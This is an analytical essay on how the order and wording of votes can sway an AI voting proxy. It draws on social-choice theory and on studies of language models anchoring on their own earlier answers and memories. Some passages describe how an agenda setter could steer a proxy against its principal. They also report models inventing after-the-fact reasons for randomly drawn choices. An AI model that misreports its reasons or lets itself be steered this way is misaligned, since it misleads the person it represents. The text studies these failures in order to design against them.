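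The versions of the paper differ on this point. In an early abstract, List calls the procedure a "modus ponens process" and attributes path dependence to failures of deductive closure, where an agent doesn't accept everything its other views imply. The December 2002 revision separates strong from weak path dependence and gives a condition for each. The abstract of List's 2004 journal article, which has the same title, refers more broadly to "certain rationality violations". It also refers to strategic voting, where the working paper refers to the expression of untruthful views. Gold and List call inconsistent dispositions of this kind "implicitly inconsistent" and keep the name "modus ponens rule".

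Aki Lehtinen, of the University of Helsinki, cites the 2004 article among results that tie path dependence to cycles, where majorities prefer one option to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. He objects that order can matter without a cycle. The surveillance example supports a similar caution about proxies, because the self-updating proxy's views on the three measures were consistent at the start and the order still changed its votes. List's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that initial dispositions stay fixed, while self-updating changes them.

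### Groups and manipulation

A single person can avoid strong path dependence by having consistent views. A group may not be able to, even if all its members are consistent. List proves that no method of combining members' views, proposition by proposition, can meet all of these conditions at once:

- It works for every combination of views that consistent members could hold.
- It gives every member equal weight.
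- It produces a verdict on every proposition.
- The order of the propositions never changes the result.

The theorem implies that under any such method, order matters for at least one combination of views, though not necessarily for every group.

This allows two kinds of manipulation. An agenda setter who wants more defence spending can schedule the tax vote last, and one who opposes it can schedule the defence vote last. Members can also gain by voting against their own views. Suppose member 3 cares most about defence and the order is tax, education, health care, defence. If she votes honestly, defence fails. If she votes against health care, which she supports, it fails by two votes to one, and the government can afford the defence increase. So a fixed timetable stops the agenda setter but not member 3. List proves that under majority voting, if the order makes no difference for a given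 set of views, no single member can gain by misstating hers.

If a proxy held to its earlier votes even against a person's instructions, she could be in member 3's position. She would have a reason to instruct the proxy to oppose health care, and it would then record that misleading instruction as one of her own statements. This is a good reason to let an instruction on a measure override any vote the proxy cast earlier.

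### A proxy with three possible principals

Applying List's example to an AI proxy extends his model, since he did not write about AI proxies. Suppose a proxy knows that its principal holds the views of one of the three members but can't tell which, and gives each member a probability of one third. It then predicts a yes with probability two thirds on each spending increase and probability zero on the tax rise. If it casts the more likely vote on each measure separately, it votes yes on all three spending increases and no on the tax rise.

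The proxy's dispositions are inconsistent even though each of its three possible principals is consistent. Taking the likelier answer on each measure amounts to a majority vote among the three, so the proxy has the same problem as the government. If it follows the priority-to-the-past rule and the tax rise comes last, it votes for a tax rise that it is certain its principal opposes.

| How the proxy votes | Education, health care, defence, tax | Average agreement with the principal | Chance that all four votes match hers |
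|---|---|---|---|
| Each measure separately | yes, yes, yes, no | 3 of 4 | 0 |
| Priority to the past, tax first, defence last | yes, yes, no, no | 2.67 of 4 | 1/3 |
| Priority to the past, tax last | yes, yes, yes, yes | 2 of 4 | 0 |

The table contains a real argument for consistency. A proxy that votes on each measure separately agrees with its principal most often, but it asks for a budget that doesn't add up and that none of the three possible principals would choose. If the principal cares about the budget as a whole, she may prefer a consistent proxy, which has a one-in-three chance of voting for exactly what she wants.

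But she can have a consistent budget that doesn't depend on the timetable. If the proxy knows all four measures in advance, it can pick one of the three members' plans before the first vote and keep to it whatever the order of votes. If it doesn't know what is coming, it can still settle the tax question first in its own reasoning, because that is the question it is certain about. This matches List's first condition, under which the path reflects importance rather than time. The proxy would then never vote for the tax rise, although which spending increase it turned down would still depend on the timetable.

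A single voter also differs from a government, whose vote for more education spending takes effect. When one proxy among thousands votes for the increase, the measure may still fail. If it does, the money is still available, and the proxy's vote is no reason to oppose defence spending. The measures that voters have adopted limit the later choices, so a proxy that wants its principal's budget to add up should check the results rather than its own earlier votes.

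One of List's solutions to the group problem is to make a single member a dictator, which is hard to defend in a government. For a proxy, the equivalent is to give one possible principal a probability above one half. The proxy's likelier vote then matches that possible principal's view on every measure, so its votes are consistent and their order has no effect. More information from the principal can therefore solve the problem.

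Another way to avoid contradictory votes is to require more than a simple majority. List shows that with *m* pairs of a proposition and its negation, a group avoids contradictory results if it accepts only what more than (*m* − 1)/*m* of its members accept. The four measures and the budget limit make five pairs, so the proxy would vote only when it was more than 80% sure. It would oppose the tax rise and abstain on all the spending. The drawback is that the proxy would often abstain in the very cases where people want it to decide for them.

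The order also has no effect when the possible principals can be placed on a single line, such as from most to least willing to spend, so that the supporters of each measure are all on one side of its opponents. The majority view is then that of the person in the middle. The three members can't be placed on such a line, because each is the only one to oppose one of the spending increases, and only someone at an end of the line can be a lone opponent.

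The same problem can affect rankings of policies, which Gold and List add to the model. In the earlier example from work by Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, there were three voters and four policies. Majorities preferred *y* to *z*, *x* to *y* and *w* to *x*, but every voter preferred *z* to *w*. Suppose a proxy thinks there is a one-third probability that its principal has the preferences of each voter. It accepts each majority ranking in turn, and it also accepts that rankings must be transitive, so that anyone who prefers *w* to *x* and *x* to *y* also prefers *w* to *y*. Together these imply that *w* ranks above *z*. The priority-to-the-past rule therefore makes the proxy choose *w* over *z*, although it is certain that its principal prefers *z*.

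When there are many possible policies, an agenda setter has some chance of finding a sequence of proposals that leads to the outcome they want. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) shows that the setter always succeeds when voters' preferences meet a condition called manipulability. This condition holds in spatial settings, where policies are positions along several dimensions, and in problems of dividing up money. The voters in the model are human, so the result shows how much control over proposals can achieve, but not how often an AI proxy would be steered this way.

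### Precedents that don't strictly bind

List's rule applies only to logical conflicts. In the surveillance example, a yes on station cameras doesn't imply a yes or a no on face matching. A proxy that followed his rule strictly and never learned from its own votes would therefore vote yes, no, no in every order. The bus vote would bind the tram vote only if the proxy also accepted a link between them, such as "if buses are worth a higher property tax, so is a tram".

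Arguments from past decisions usually rely on looser links. *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent*, a study of slippery slopes, describes one argument as leading to another when it makes the later one more likely without strictly implying it. A proxy required to be consistent in this looser sense would need a standard for how similar two measures must be, and whoever words a measure could influence how similar it looks. For example, a ballot might describe face matching as a way "to make full use of the cameras that voters approved", which could prompt the proxy to consider its earlier vote before privacy.

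In an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, people chose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600 people. When they were told that the first programme would save 200 people, 72% chose it. When they were told that 400 people would die under it, 78% chose the other programme, although the choice was the same. Gold and List suggest that such framing effects occur because different wordings lead people to consider background questions in different orders, which changes the answer when their dispositions conflict. If the same applied to proxies, an agenda setter could steer one through the wording of a single measure.

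In *Path Dependence in the Law*, Hathaway distinguishes three ways in which earlier decisions shape later ones. Increasing-returns path dependence comes from economics, evolutionary path dependence from biology, and sequencing path dependence from rational choice theory. In the increasing-returns kind, each step makes another step in the same direction easier or more rewarding.

In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, the law professor Eugene Volokh gives an example that resembles the surveillance measures. A city considers putting video cameras on street lamps and may later add face recognition. Volokh imagines that 20% of voters oppose any cameras, 20% want cameras without face recognition, and 60% want both. But 30% of each of the last two groups would vote against the cameras because they cost too much.

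The cameras therefore get 70% of the 80% who like them in principle, or 56%. If the city had proposed cameras with face recognition from the start, the proposal would have got only 42%. But once the city has paid for the cameras, face recognition costs little extra, and all of the 60% who like it in principle vote for it. The 14% who voted for the cameras but not for face recognition have helped bring about the result they like least, even though no one's underlying preferences have changed.

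These percentages are invented, and Volokh acknowledges that it is usually very hard to tell whether one legal change caused another. The example still shows why a proxy shouldn't just repeat its earlier votes. Eighteen per cent of these voters oppose the cameras because of their price but want face recognition once the city has paid for them. A proxy that stood by its vote against the cameras would wrongly vote against face recognition too. A proxy that relied on the voters' statements and knew the city had bought the cameras could vote correctly both times.

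The rule would also hurt people who want cameras but not face recognition. If their proxies had to treat a yes on cameras as a precedent for face recognition, these people would do better to have the proxies vote against cameras. Volokh calls this loss a "slippery slope inefficiency", in which voters reject a good measure because they fear what it will lead to. He suggests that a constitutional right can help, because people who trust the courts to block the later step can safely support the first one. A principal's instruction never to vote for face recognition could serve the same purpose, if it overrides any precedent.

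The Volokh Conspiracy's *Attitude-Altering Slippery Slopes* describes another mechanism, close to self-updating, in which people may take a law's existence as a sign that its justifications are sound, and then accept other proposals that rest on the same justifications. This makes some sense for a person, because a law reflects what many other people thought, but a proxy that reasoned this way from its own earlier vote would be relying only on its own guess.

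Volokh also notes that political leaders may refuse to abandon a failing policy because that would mean admitting a mistake. Some of the consistency in human voting records may have this cause. A proxy has no pride to protect, so it shouldn't copy this kind of consistency.

### Commitment and evidence

The main objection to standing by past votes is that a commitment can limit what the proxy should do without being evidence of what the principal wants. Suppose an assistant books a hotel in his employer's name by mistake. The employer may have to pay for the room, and she may even be sensible to use it. But the booking doesn't show that she wanted the trip, and a new assistant who finds it shouldn't book the same hotel next year.

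Someone who values consistency can accept this and have the proxy keep two records. The *preference record* holds the principal's own statements, and the proxy uses it to estimate her views. The *commitment record* holds the votes that other people have relied on. It also lists who relied on them, what harm a reversal would do and when the commitment ends. The proxy uses this record only to decide whether a reversal would do more good than harm.

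The records need to be separate because a correction may change only one of them. If the resident tells her proxy that she never wanted the bus levy, the proxy adds her message to the preference record as strong evidence. But the city's contract with the bus company still exists, so the entry in the commitment record doesn't change.

A small calculation shows how the two records could work together. Let *p* be the estimated probability that the principal favours the vote that keeps the commitment, apart from any cost of reversal. Let *v* be how much it matters to her that the measure goes her way, and *k* what a reversal would cost her. Keeping the commitment is worth *pv*, and reversing it is worth (1 − *p*)*v* − *k*. The proxy should therefore reverse only when

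*p* < 1/2 − *k* / (2*v*)

When a reversal has no downside, the threshold is one half and the proxy votes as it would under the statements-only rule. When *k* is at least as large as *v*, the proxy never reverses, as under the priority-to-the-past rule. Most cases will fall between these two. A single vote rarely decides the outcome, but if the downside of a reversal arises only when the measure fails, the low chance of being decisive reduces *k* and *v* by the same factor and leaves the threshold unchanged.

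In the surveillance example, suppose the voters approve the station cameras and the city signs a contract that also covers face-matching software. If the harm to the principal from cancelling the software would equal a fifth of what the issue is worth to her, the proxy should vote yes when the probability that she would accept face matching is above 0.4. Based on her own statements, that probability is 0.44 for stations, so the proxy votes yes because of the contract. The probability is 0.34 for city-wide face matching, so the proxy would vote no even if a reversal there did her as much harm.

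With the votes in this order, the self-updating proxy voted yes on city-wide matching because its earlier votes had raised its prediction from 0.34 to 0.60. With separate records, the prediction stays at 0.34 however many earlier votes the proxy has cast. An agenda setter can still change votes on which the proxy was nearly undecided, but can't use each of those votes to shift the next prediction.

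The agenda setter could still try to raise *k*. If the loss from a reversal exceeded about a third of what the issue is worth to the principal, the proxy would approve city-wide face matching as well. A council could arrange this by signing contracts with heavy cancellation fees. If the principal would really have to pay those fees, she might well vote the same way herself, so the proxy isn't misreading her. But a proxy that accepted the council's estimate of the fees could be misled, and it shouldn't count a contractor's losses as hers unless she has said something that suggests she cares about them.

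Even a proxy that honours its commitments should use the shareholder's own statements to decide how much her credibility is worth, and therefore how firmly to stand by its earlier votes. It has much more reason to stand by them if she has told it that she wants companies to find her predictable than if she has said nothing of the kind.

The language model should estimate *p* in a fresh session that contains only the preference record, as under the statements-only rule. Ordinary software can then calculate the threshold from the commitment record and compare *p* with it.

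## Whether language models can set aside their own earlier answers

To keep a proxy's own votes from influencing its estimate of the principal's views, an engineer could show the language model the whole record and tell it to disregard the votes the proxy cast, or could remove those votes before the model reads the record. No published experiment seems to compare the two approaches in a voting proxy. But studies of how models respond to their own earlier answers, both within a conversation and in stored memory, favour removal.

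### One answer and the next question

Armstrong (2026) ran the most direct test in *Written Once, Read Differently*. Armstrong asked 22 open-weight models (models anyone can download and inspect) yes-or-no questions about 120 topics, which were activities, foods, animals, and social groups such as lawyers and nurses. Each topic had six questions. The questions about chess included whether it is a sport, whether it is physically demanding and whether it is mainly a hobby. Pairing each topic's questions with one another, in both orders, gave 3,600 pairs.

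Each conversation began with an instruction to answer as a randomly selected adult in an opinion survey. The model then read the first question and a yes or no answer that Armstrong had written in its place, and answered the second question itself. The two versions of a conversation differed in only one word, so any difference in the second answer came from that word.

Write *y*₁ for the chance of a yes to the second question when the first answer was yes, and *y*₀ for the same chance when the first answer was no. Armstrong's measure, called the *coupling*, is the difference in log-odds:

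coupling = ln(*y*₁ / (1 − *y*₁)) − ln(*y*₀ / (1 − *y*₀))

If a yes to the first question raises the chance of a second yes from 0.5 to 0.6, the coupling is 0.41. A negative coupling means that a first yes makes a second yes less likely.

Changing the first answer moved the probability of a yes to the second question, up or down, by an average of 0.06 to 0.22 in 21 of the 22 models. In the other, Qwen3-0.6B, one of the smallest, the average was 0.71. If a model draws its answers at random, using the same random number in both versions of a conversation, the average change is also the share of second answers that differ between the versions. In those 21 models, between 6 and 22 answers in a hundred would therefore depend on what the model had supposedly said before.

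The two largest models tested were also affected, with an average of 0.06 for Llama-3.1-70B and 0.12 for Qwen2.5-72B. Both are much weaker than the strongest commercial models of 2026, which Armstrong could not have examined in this way because their developers don't release them for download.

These averages may understate the effect on close questions. Nineteen of the models were instruction-tuned, which means a developer had trained them further to follow instructions. In about two-thirds of their test pairs, the model gave its second answer a probability of at least 99% when shown the second question alone. Those probabilities had little room to change, whereas many of a proxy's guesses are close to even.

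### A yes can make the next yes less likely

The self-updating proxy in the surveillance example moved towards surveillance after voting yes on station cameras. Many of Armstrong's models moved the other way. In 15 of the 19 instruction-tuned models, a yes raised the chance of a second yes for fewer than half the pairs. In Llama-3.1-8B, it did so for only 19% of pairs.

Some of this is sensible, since a person who calls a tomato a fruit is less likely to call it a vegetable. But the models' patterns differed widely even though they all answered the same questions. The clearest comparison is between *base models*, which have only learned to predict text, and instruction-tuned versions of the same models.

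| Model | Average change in the chance of a yes | Pairs where a yes made another yes more likely |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, base | 0.15 | 93% |
| Mistral-7B, instruction-tuned | 0.09 | 48% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | 0.09 | 63% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, instruction-tuned | 0.09 | 44% |
| Qwen3-4B, base | 0.07 | 74% |
| Qwen3-4B, instruction-tuned | 0.17 | 52% |
| Qwen3-4B, later instruction-tuned version | 0.17 | 12% |

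The last model in the table also reacted strongly to its *system prompt*, the standing instructions given before a conversation. When Armstrong told it to be a helpful assistant instead of a survey respondent, the share of positive pairs rose from 12% to 81%. Armstrong tested five other models with both prompts, and their shares changed much less. The largest change was in Qwen2.5-7B, from 44% to 62%.

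If voting proxies behave like this, an agenda setter who wants city-wide face matching can't assume that early votes for mild measures will help. With some models, opening with an extreme proposal that the proxy is sure to reject might work better. This uncertainty makes steering harder unless the setter can test the software on made-up profiles, but it doesn't help the principal, because her votes still depend on the order of the agenda. Her proxy's supplier could also accidentally reverse the effect by rewording the system prompt or switching to a newer version of the model.

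A shift can be reasonable in this experiment, because the survey prompt asks the model to play one unnamed adult and gives no other information about that person. The first answer is then the only description of the character, so a model playing the part well should take account of it. A proxy has a real principal, whose statements might outweigh the earlier answer. Armstrong's models had no such statements, so the results don't show how much a detailed profile would reduce the effect.

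### How large a shift it takes to change a vote

In the surveillance example, the proxy that follows Bayes' rule votes yes on station cameras (M1) and then estimates a 0.53 chance that the principal supports face matching at stations (M2). If it had voted no on M1, its estimate would be 0.27. This gap of 0.26 is larger than the average gap in 21 of Armstrong's 22 models, so the example may exaggerate how much one earlier vote affects a language model.

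A smaller gap can still change a vote. Based on the principal's statements alone, the chance that she supports M2 is 0.44. Suppose that a language model's gap is centered on this figure and that an earlier yes raises the prediction. Any gap above 0.12 then raises it above one half and changes the vote to yes. Seven of the 19 instruction-tuned models had an average gap that large. City-wide face matching (M3) starts at 0.34 and would need a gap of 0.32, which only Qwen3-0.6B reached.

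Several earlier votes might together influence a proxy more than a single vote does. Armstrong tested only a single earlier answer, so the experiment can't show whether this happens. Kim and colleagues saw a levelling-off after about five answers, which suggests a limit, but their model answered the same question every time, while a proxy votes on different measures.

### Removing the effect from inside the model

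Armstrong also looked for the source of the effect. Each layer of a language model represents every word in a text as a long list of numbers. Armstrong recorded the lists at the words "yes" and "no" and subtracted one from the other. The result, the *commitment direction*, shows how the model's internal state differs between having said yes and having said no to the same question.

When two questions had similar commitment directions, the first answer tended to shift the second the same way. The rank correlation between this similarity and the coupling ranged from 0.43 to 0.85 across models. It remained positive, between 0.27 and 0.68, after Armstrong controlled for similarity in the questions' wording and in the model's state before it answered.

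The directions for different topics also overlapped a great deal. Armstrong averaged them into one direction per model and suppressed it in a band of layers by replacing the model's position along it with the average position on ordinary text. This left at most 15% of the coupling in any instruction-tuned model, while suppressing a random direction left at least 75%.

This casts doubt on one of the safeguards in the surveillance example. There, a vote on library hours had no effect on later votes because the proxy's model treated library hours and surveillance as unrelated. If a language model stores "yes" in much the same form whatever the topic, a yes on library hours might still affect its answer on cameras. Armstrong only paired questions about the same thing, which doesn't show that this happens. But an engineer can't rule it out just because the topics are unrelated.

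As a side effect, suppressing the direction in Gemma-2-27B raised *perplexity*, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, to about 15 times its normal level. Most of the increase came from suppressing the direction at the first word or symbol of the text, which many models use in an unusual way. When Armstrong left that position unchanged, perplexity rose by at most 1.3% in 18 of the 19 instruction-tuned models and by 10% in Gemma-2-27B.

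A more serious problem for a proxy is that the edit also changed some answers to questions shown without any earlier answers. Sixteen of the 19 models gave the same yes or no as before the edit on at least 90% of these questions, but Qwen2.5-0.5B did so on only 78%, Qwen3-4B on 66% and Qwen3-1.7B on 60%. The shared direction seems to encode part of a model's general tendency to say yes or no. A proxy built on one of these three models would therefore vote differently on some questions after the edit, even if it had no voting record.

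The edit might also remove the influence of votes that the principal cast in person, which the proxy should learn from. A model may represent her yes in much the same way as its own. Armstrong studied only answers in the model's own turn, so it isn't clear whether suppressing the direction would also reduce the influence of her votes. Armstrong describes the edit as an analysis tool and advises against deploying it without testing it on the intended task. Removing proxy-cast votes from the text is simpler, and it works with commercial models whose internals an engineer can't access.

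Armstrong wrote the first answers instead of having the models generate them, and says the results might differ with generated answers. All the questions were short and had only two possible answers. The prompts didn't tell the models to ignore their earlier answers, so the experiment measures their default behavior.

### Deciding the same question twice

A council may vote on the same levy more than once. The proxy then faces a decision it has made before, and it may be able to see its earlier vote. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) studied a similar situation with questions of fact in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*.

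The researchers asked models which of two latitudes was correct for a given city, then asked for a final answer in a second prompt. That prompt showed the model's first answer or replaced it with "xx". It also reported advice from a fictitious second model, with a stated accuracy of between 50% and 100%. The advice agreed with the first answer, disagreed with it, or was also replaced with "xx". Gemma 3 12B, a small open-weight model from Google, answered 2,000 questions in each of the 36 combinations.

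Gemma changed its answer 32.5% of the time when its first answer was hidden and 13.1% of the time when it was visible. With the first answer visible, Gemma changed it only when the advice disagreed. A third of the trials included contrary advice, so Gemma must have changed its answer in about 39% of those trials.

Keeping an answer when nothing new has come up is reasonable, and a proxy that votes twice on an identical levy should normally vote the same way. The worrying result is that seeing its own answer made the model more confident in it, although the answer contained no new information about the city. Kumaran and colleagues call this *choice-supportive bias*, a term from research on human decisions. In a proxy, this bias would have the same effect as counting the principal's statements twice.

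Hiding the earlier answer also has a drawback. Gemma sometimes changed its answer even when the prompt included neither its first answer nor any advice, because it sampled its answers partly at random and the wording of the prompt had changed. A proxy that votes in fresh sessions will also vote inconsistently on close questions unless it averages several readings of the principal's statements.

Kumaran and colleagues also found that models gave much more weight to advice that contradicted them than to advice that agreed, a difference Bayes' rule doesn't justify. A proxy with this habit would probably respond quickly when its principal objected to a vote. But it might respond just as quickly to a campaign group's argument against the levy in the ballot text, so an engineer can't count on its openness to criticism to protect the principal.

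### Reasons written after the choice

A proxy often has to explain its votes. If it writes the explanation after voting, the vote may shape the reasons it gives.

Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, tested this while examining claims that language models deceive people. Shkolnikov gave two open-weight models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, ten numbered options and told them to choose one secretly and reply only with "DONE". The text up to that point was identical in every run, so no particular choice could exist yet. When Shkolnikov later asked which option the models had chosen, their answers were spread across all ten.

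In another version, Shkolnikov let the model draw a choice at random and put that choice into the conversation. The model's later preference matched the draw in about 99% of cases. Most of this is accurate recall, since the question was which option the model had chosen. The figure therefore does not estimate how often a proxy's later votes would follow its first one.

The explanations are more relevant to a voting proxy. When Shkolnikov asked the models to explain their choice, they gave reasons that fitted the option they had drawn by chance. Suppose a proxy is evenly split on the bus levy and a random draw produces a yes. In its notice to the resident, it may then write that it voted yes because she values public transport. If the proxy saves that sentence, a later session could read it as a fact about her, with no sign that it was written to explain a random vote.

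In a control condition, the prompt supplied both a choice and a reason for it, and the models later gave that reason. This suggests a practical remedy in which the proxy saves the statements it is relying on before it votes, then quotes them in the notice. A vote decided by chance would have few statements behind it, or statements supporting both sides, and the proxy could disclose this in the notice.

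Saved reasoning can also contain the earlier answer. In another of Shkolnikov's experiments, the models reasoned in writing before he measured which answer they preferred, and about 87% of these texts already stated the answer. Part of the measurement therefore reflected the models' consistency with what they had just written. Shkolnikov repeated the measurement with each text cut off before the first sentence in which the model committed to an answer. An engineer who wants to reuse a proxy's analysis of the principal's messages could make the same cut, so that the proxy sees the analysis without the vote in its next session.

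### Training and prompting against the bias

Zhuang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Alleviating Choice Supportive Bias in LLM with Reasoning Dependency Generation*, tried to remove this bias through training. They measured it with two tests. In the memory test, a model chose among five options with ten features each, then said which option each feature belonged to. In the evaluation test, it explained what certain neutral features meant for the chosen option and for the rejected ones. GPT-4o scored how far each explanation favoured or disparaged the option, on a scale from −5 to 5.

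Before training, GPT-4o-mini correctly matched 66% of the good features of the option it had chosen, but only 34% of those of the options it had rejected. In the evaluation test, the features were neutral, but its explanations scored an average of 1.76 for chosen options and −2.54 for rejected ones.

Zhuang and colleagues then fine-tuned four models on 2,500 artificial examples. Most examples paired two assessments of the same feature, once as part of a chosen option and once as part of a rejected one. This taught the models to judge the feature regardless of the choice. The remaining examples trained them to rely on the stated facts. On average, the bias fell by 81.5% in the memory test and by 94.3% in the evaluation test. GPT-4o-mini's two evaluation scores moved to 0.13 and −0.10.

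The training removed the imbalance in GPT-4o-mini's memory but did not improve its memory overall. The model now matched 47% of the chosen option's good features and 53% of the others, so the average stayed at about 50%. Removing the imbalance is still what a proxy needs, because an agenda setter can't exploit an error that doesn't depend on the proxy's earlier vote.

Prompts alone did less well. Zhuang and colleagues tried four kinds, and none reduced the bias in both tests for every model. Asking the models to reason step by step reduced it by an average of 88% in the evaluation test. In the memory test, however, the same request increased Qwen3-235B's bias, which had been very small. Its average gap between chosen and rejected options rose from 0.04 to 0.22. An engineer who adds a warning about earlier votes to a proxy's prompt should therefore check that it reduces the bias.

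None of this training taught a model to disregard a vote as evidence about a person. The options came with neat lists of features, unlike ballot measures, and each model went through only 50 trials per test. An engineer could adapt the method by writing pairs of examples in which the principal's statements and the correct prediction stay the same but the proxy-cast votes are opposite. Even if that worked, the training might not carry over to unfamiliar kinds of measures, a risk that leaving the votes out avoids.

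### Past actions in stored memory

So far the earlier answer has been in the same conversation as the new question. A proxy that votes over several years would more likely keep a database of past measures and votes and look up the most similar ones before each new vote.

*How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studied three AI agents with this kind of memory. One wrote code to answer questions about patients' health records, one predicted the path a car should take, and one identified attacks on computer networks. Before each task, the agent retrieved one to four similar tasks from memory, along with what it had done in each. In most of the experiments, all three ran on GPT-4o-mini, an older and fairly small model.

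Each agent started with 100 or 180 stored examples, and Xiong and colleagues compared four rules for adding to them. The table shows the share of tasks each agent got right.

| What the agent added to its memory | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Everything it did | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| What a language model approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
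| What passed a check against the right answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Two of the three agents did clearly worse when they stored everything than when they stored nothing. Xiong and colleagues trace this to what they call *experience-following*. The more a new task resembled one in memory, the more closely the agent's output resembled its output on the earlier task, whether or not that output had been right. They saw the same pattern with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.

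One experiment tested how errors spread by comparing each driving run with a version that retrieved the same past tasks but replaced the agent's stored output with the correct path. From the start, the agent did worse with its own output. The gap grew over the run when the agent stored everything, or whatever a language model approved. In a separate test, the driving agent started with some deliberately corrupted examples. Its success rate fell within 500 tasks, although it added nothing to its memory.

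A proxy with this kind of memory would retrieve its earlier vote on buses when asked to vote on a tram, and would tend to copy it. Whoever drafts the measures could exploit this by writing a mild early measure in almost the same words as the one they care about, so that the proxy is more likely to retrieve the first vote and repeat it. Xiong and colleagues didn't study this kind of manipulation, but it follows from how their agents retrieved past tasks.

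Checking entries before storing them worked well when the check was reliable. For a voting proxy, the only equivalent of the right answer is the principal's own view, so a reliable check would mean asking her about each vote. It is much easier to have another language model judge whether a vote looks right, but that check is unreliable because the other model is also guessing her view. In the experiment, this kind of check nearly doubled the health-records agent's success rate but made the driving agent perform worse than if it had stored nothing.

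The quality of the check also mattered for deletion. Xiong and colleagues let the agents delete stored examples that had repeatedly led to poor results. With the strict check, deletion raised the network agent's success from 63.3% to 67.7%. When a language model judged the results, deletion lowered the agent's success from 60.7% to 53.1%, partly because the model sometimes removed good examples. Asking a proxy to delete the mistakes from its own voting record could therefore make the record worse.

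### Summaries that outlast the actions behind them

Many agents also store rules and summaries drawn from past tasks. A proxy, for example, might note that the resident "supports transport spending". Such notes are shorter than a full log and easier to use.

Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, describe how an error in an agent's note can persist after the note is deleted. The agent acts on the note and stores a record of what it did. Deleting the note doesn't change that record, and when the agent later summarizes the record, the new summary contains the same error. They call this *error reproduction*.

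Wang and colleagues proposed Anti-Persistence, a memory design that stores past attempts and their outcomes but no summaries. Before each task, the agent can use these records to write itself advice, which it discards after the task. They compared this design with three other kinds of memory on simulated household tasks, online shopping and school science experiments, using three open-weight models. Each agent went through ten rounds of memory updates, with a test on new tasks after each round.

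After the last round, agents with the new design succeeded in 59.9% of the test tasks, averaged over the nine combinations of model and task. Agents that stored only past attempts succeeded in 53.5%, those that stored only summaries in 49.0%, and those that stored both in 49.3%. Part of the new design's lead may come from the fact that it also chose, for each task, what kind of advice to write, if any.

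A narrower comparison comes closer to isolating the effect of storing summaries. Wang and colleagues had agents write advice for the current task as usual, then either discard it or store it for later. When Llama-4-Scout stored its advice instead of discarding it, its success rate fell from 54.7% to 26.7% on household tasks and from 46.3% to 34.0% on shopping tasks. Qwen3-Coder-Next's success rate fell less, from 96.0% to 92.7% on household tasks and from 54.0% to 47.3% on shopping tasks.

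Stored advice did harm in all four settings, but these results don't show that error reproduction caused the harm. As evidence for that mechanism, Wang and colleagues report only an association between earlier summaries and later ones. Old advice could also do harm because it doesn't suit the new task.

The experiment supports rebuilding a principal's profile for each vote instead of keeping a running summary, but it doesn't support building that profile from the proxy's own votes. Unlike those votes, the past actions that the agents in the experiment stored each came with an outcome, such as whether the agent had bought the right product.

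The design that discarded summaries needed fewer calls to the language model, on average, than the other three, partly because some agents finished their tasks in fewer steps. A voting proxy probably wouldn't save calls this way, because a vote takes only one step and rebuilding the profile adds another. For someone who votes on a few hundred measures a year, the extra cost should be small.

An engineer who deletes a wrong note from a proxy's memory should also exclude any votes or notices that resulted from it from the input used to write the next profile. Otherwise, the new profile may repeat the error.

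### Changing the order of the tasks

In one of the memory experiments, Xiong and colleagues changed the order of the tasks by sorting the health-records and driving tasks into three groups of similar tasks and having the agents finish one group before starting the next. For comparison, they ran one version of each agent on the unsorted tasks, using the strict check and deleting some of the stored examples. The agents generally succeeded about as often on the sorted tasks as that version did on the unsorted ones.

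This is mildly reassuring about order, but every growing memory in that test used the strict check, which kept out most of the agent's mistakes. Xiong and colleagues didn't report how sorting affects an agent that stores everything, which would more closely resemble a self-updating proxy. They also measured total success, while an agenda setter usually cares about one particular proposal. The order of votes could change the result on that proposal while leaving the proxy's overall accuracy about the same.

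## Whether the principal's statements stay independent of the proxy's votes

The proof that the statements-only rule removes order effects assumes that the principal's statements don't depend on which measures came before. Suppose the resident reads a notice that her proxy voted yes on the bus levy. A week later she tells it that public transport has always mattered to her. The proxy counts this remark in full, as an own statement, when it votes on the tram. If she made the remark only because of the notice, the bus vote has influenced the tram vote through her.

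Psychologists have studied something similar, called *choice blindness*, in which people fail to notice that a choice presented as their own is not the one they made.

### People who defend answers they did not give

Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, gave 160 people in a Swedish park a survey of 12 moral statements. One version asked, for example, whether the state should be allowed to monitor email on a large scale to fight crime and terrorism. The researchers then used a glued slip of paper to secretly reverse the wording of two statements, so that a person who had opposed monitoring now appeared to support it. When asked to read out and explain their answers, 69% of participants accepted at least one of the two reversals. Just over half argued clearly for the opposite of their original view at least once.

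During Sweden's 2010 election campaign, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues asked people about 12 issues that divided the left-wing and right-wing coalitions (*How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, 2013). For 113 participants, the researchers secretly altered enough answers to move the overall score to the other coalition's side. These participants corrected only 22% of the altered answers they discussed, and 92% accepted an overall score that contradicted their original position. Their voting intention then moved towards the false score by an average of 15.9 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 1.7 points among 47 participants with unaltered answers.

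Hall and colleagues report that 48% of the first group were open to changing sides, but this includes 12% who were undecided both before and after. About 10% switched from one coalition to the other, and another 19% went from a clear preference to none.

These researchers told participants about the trick straight away, so they couldn't see whether the changes lasted. Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, waited a week. They ran the same experiment twice at a Swedish university, with 140 and then 232 people. Participants rated 12 political proposals on a tablet. It then showed them four of their answers, after moving two to the opposite side of the scale. Participants accepted 52% of the altered answers in the first experiment and 50% in the second. The table shows how many answers had changed sides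 when participants rated the same proposals again, with the first experiment's figure first in each pair.

| Type of answer | Changed sides minutes later | Changed sides a week later |
|---|---|---|
| Altered, and the participant accepted it | 73%, 67% | 41%, 47% |
| Altered, and the participant corrected it | 10%, 6% | 10%, 8% |
| Not altered | 11%, 13% | 12%, 17% |

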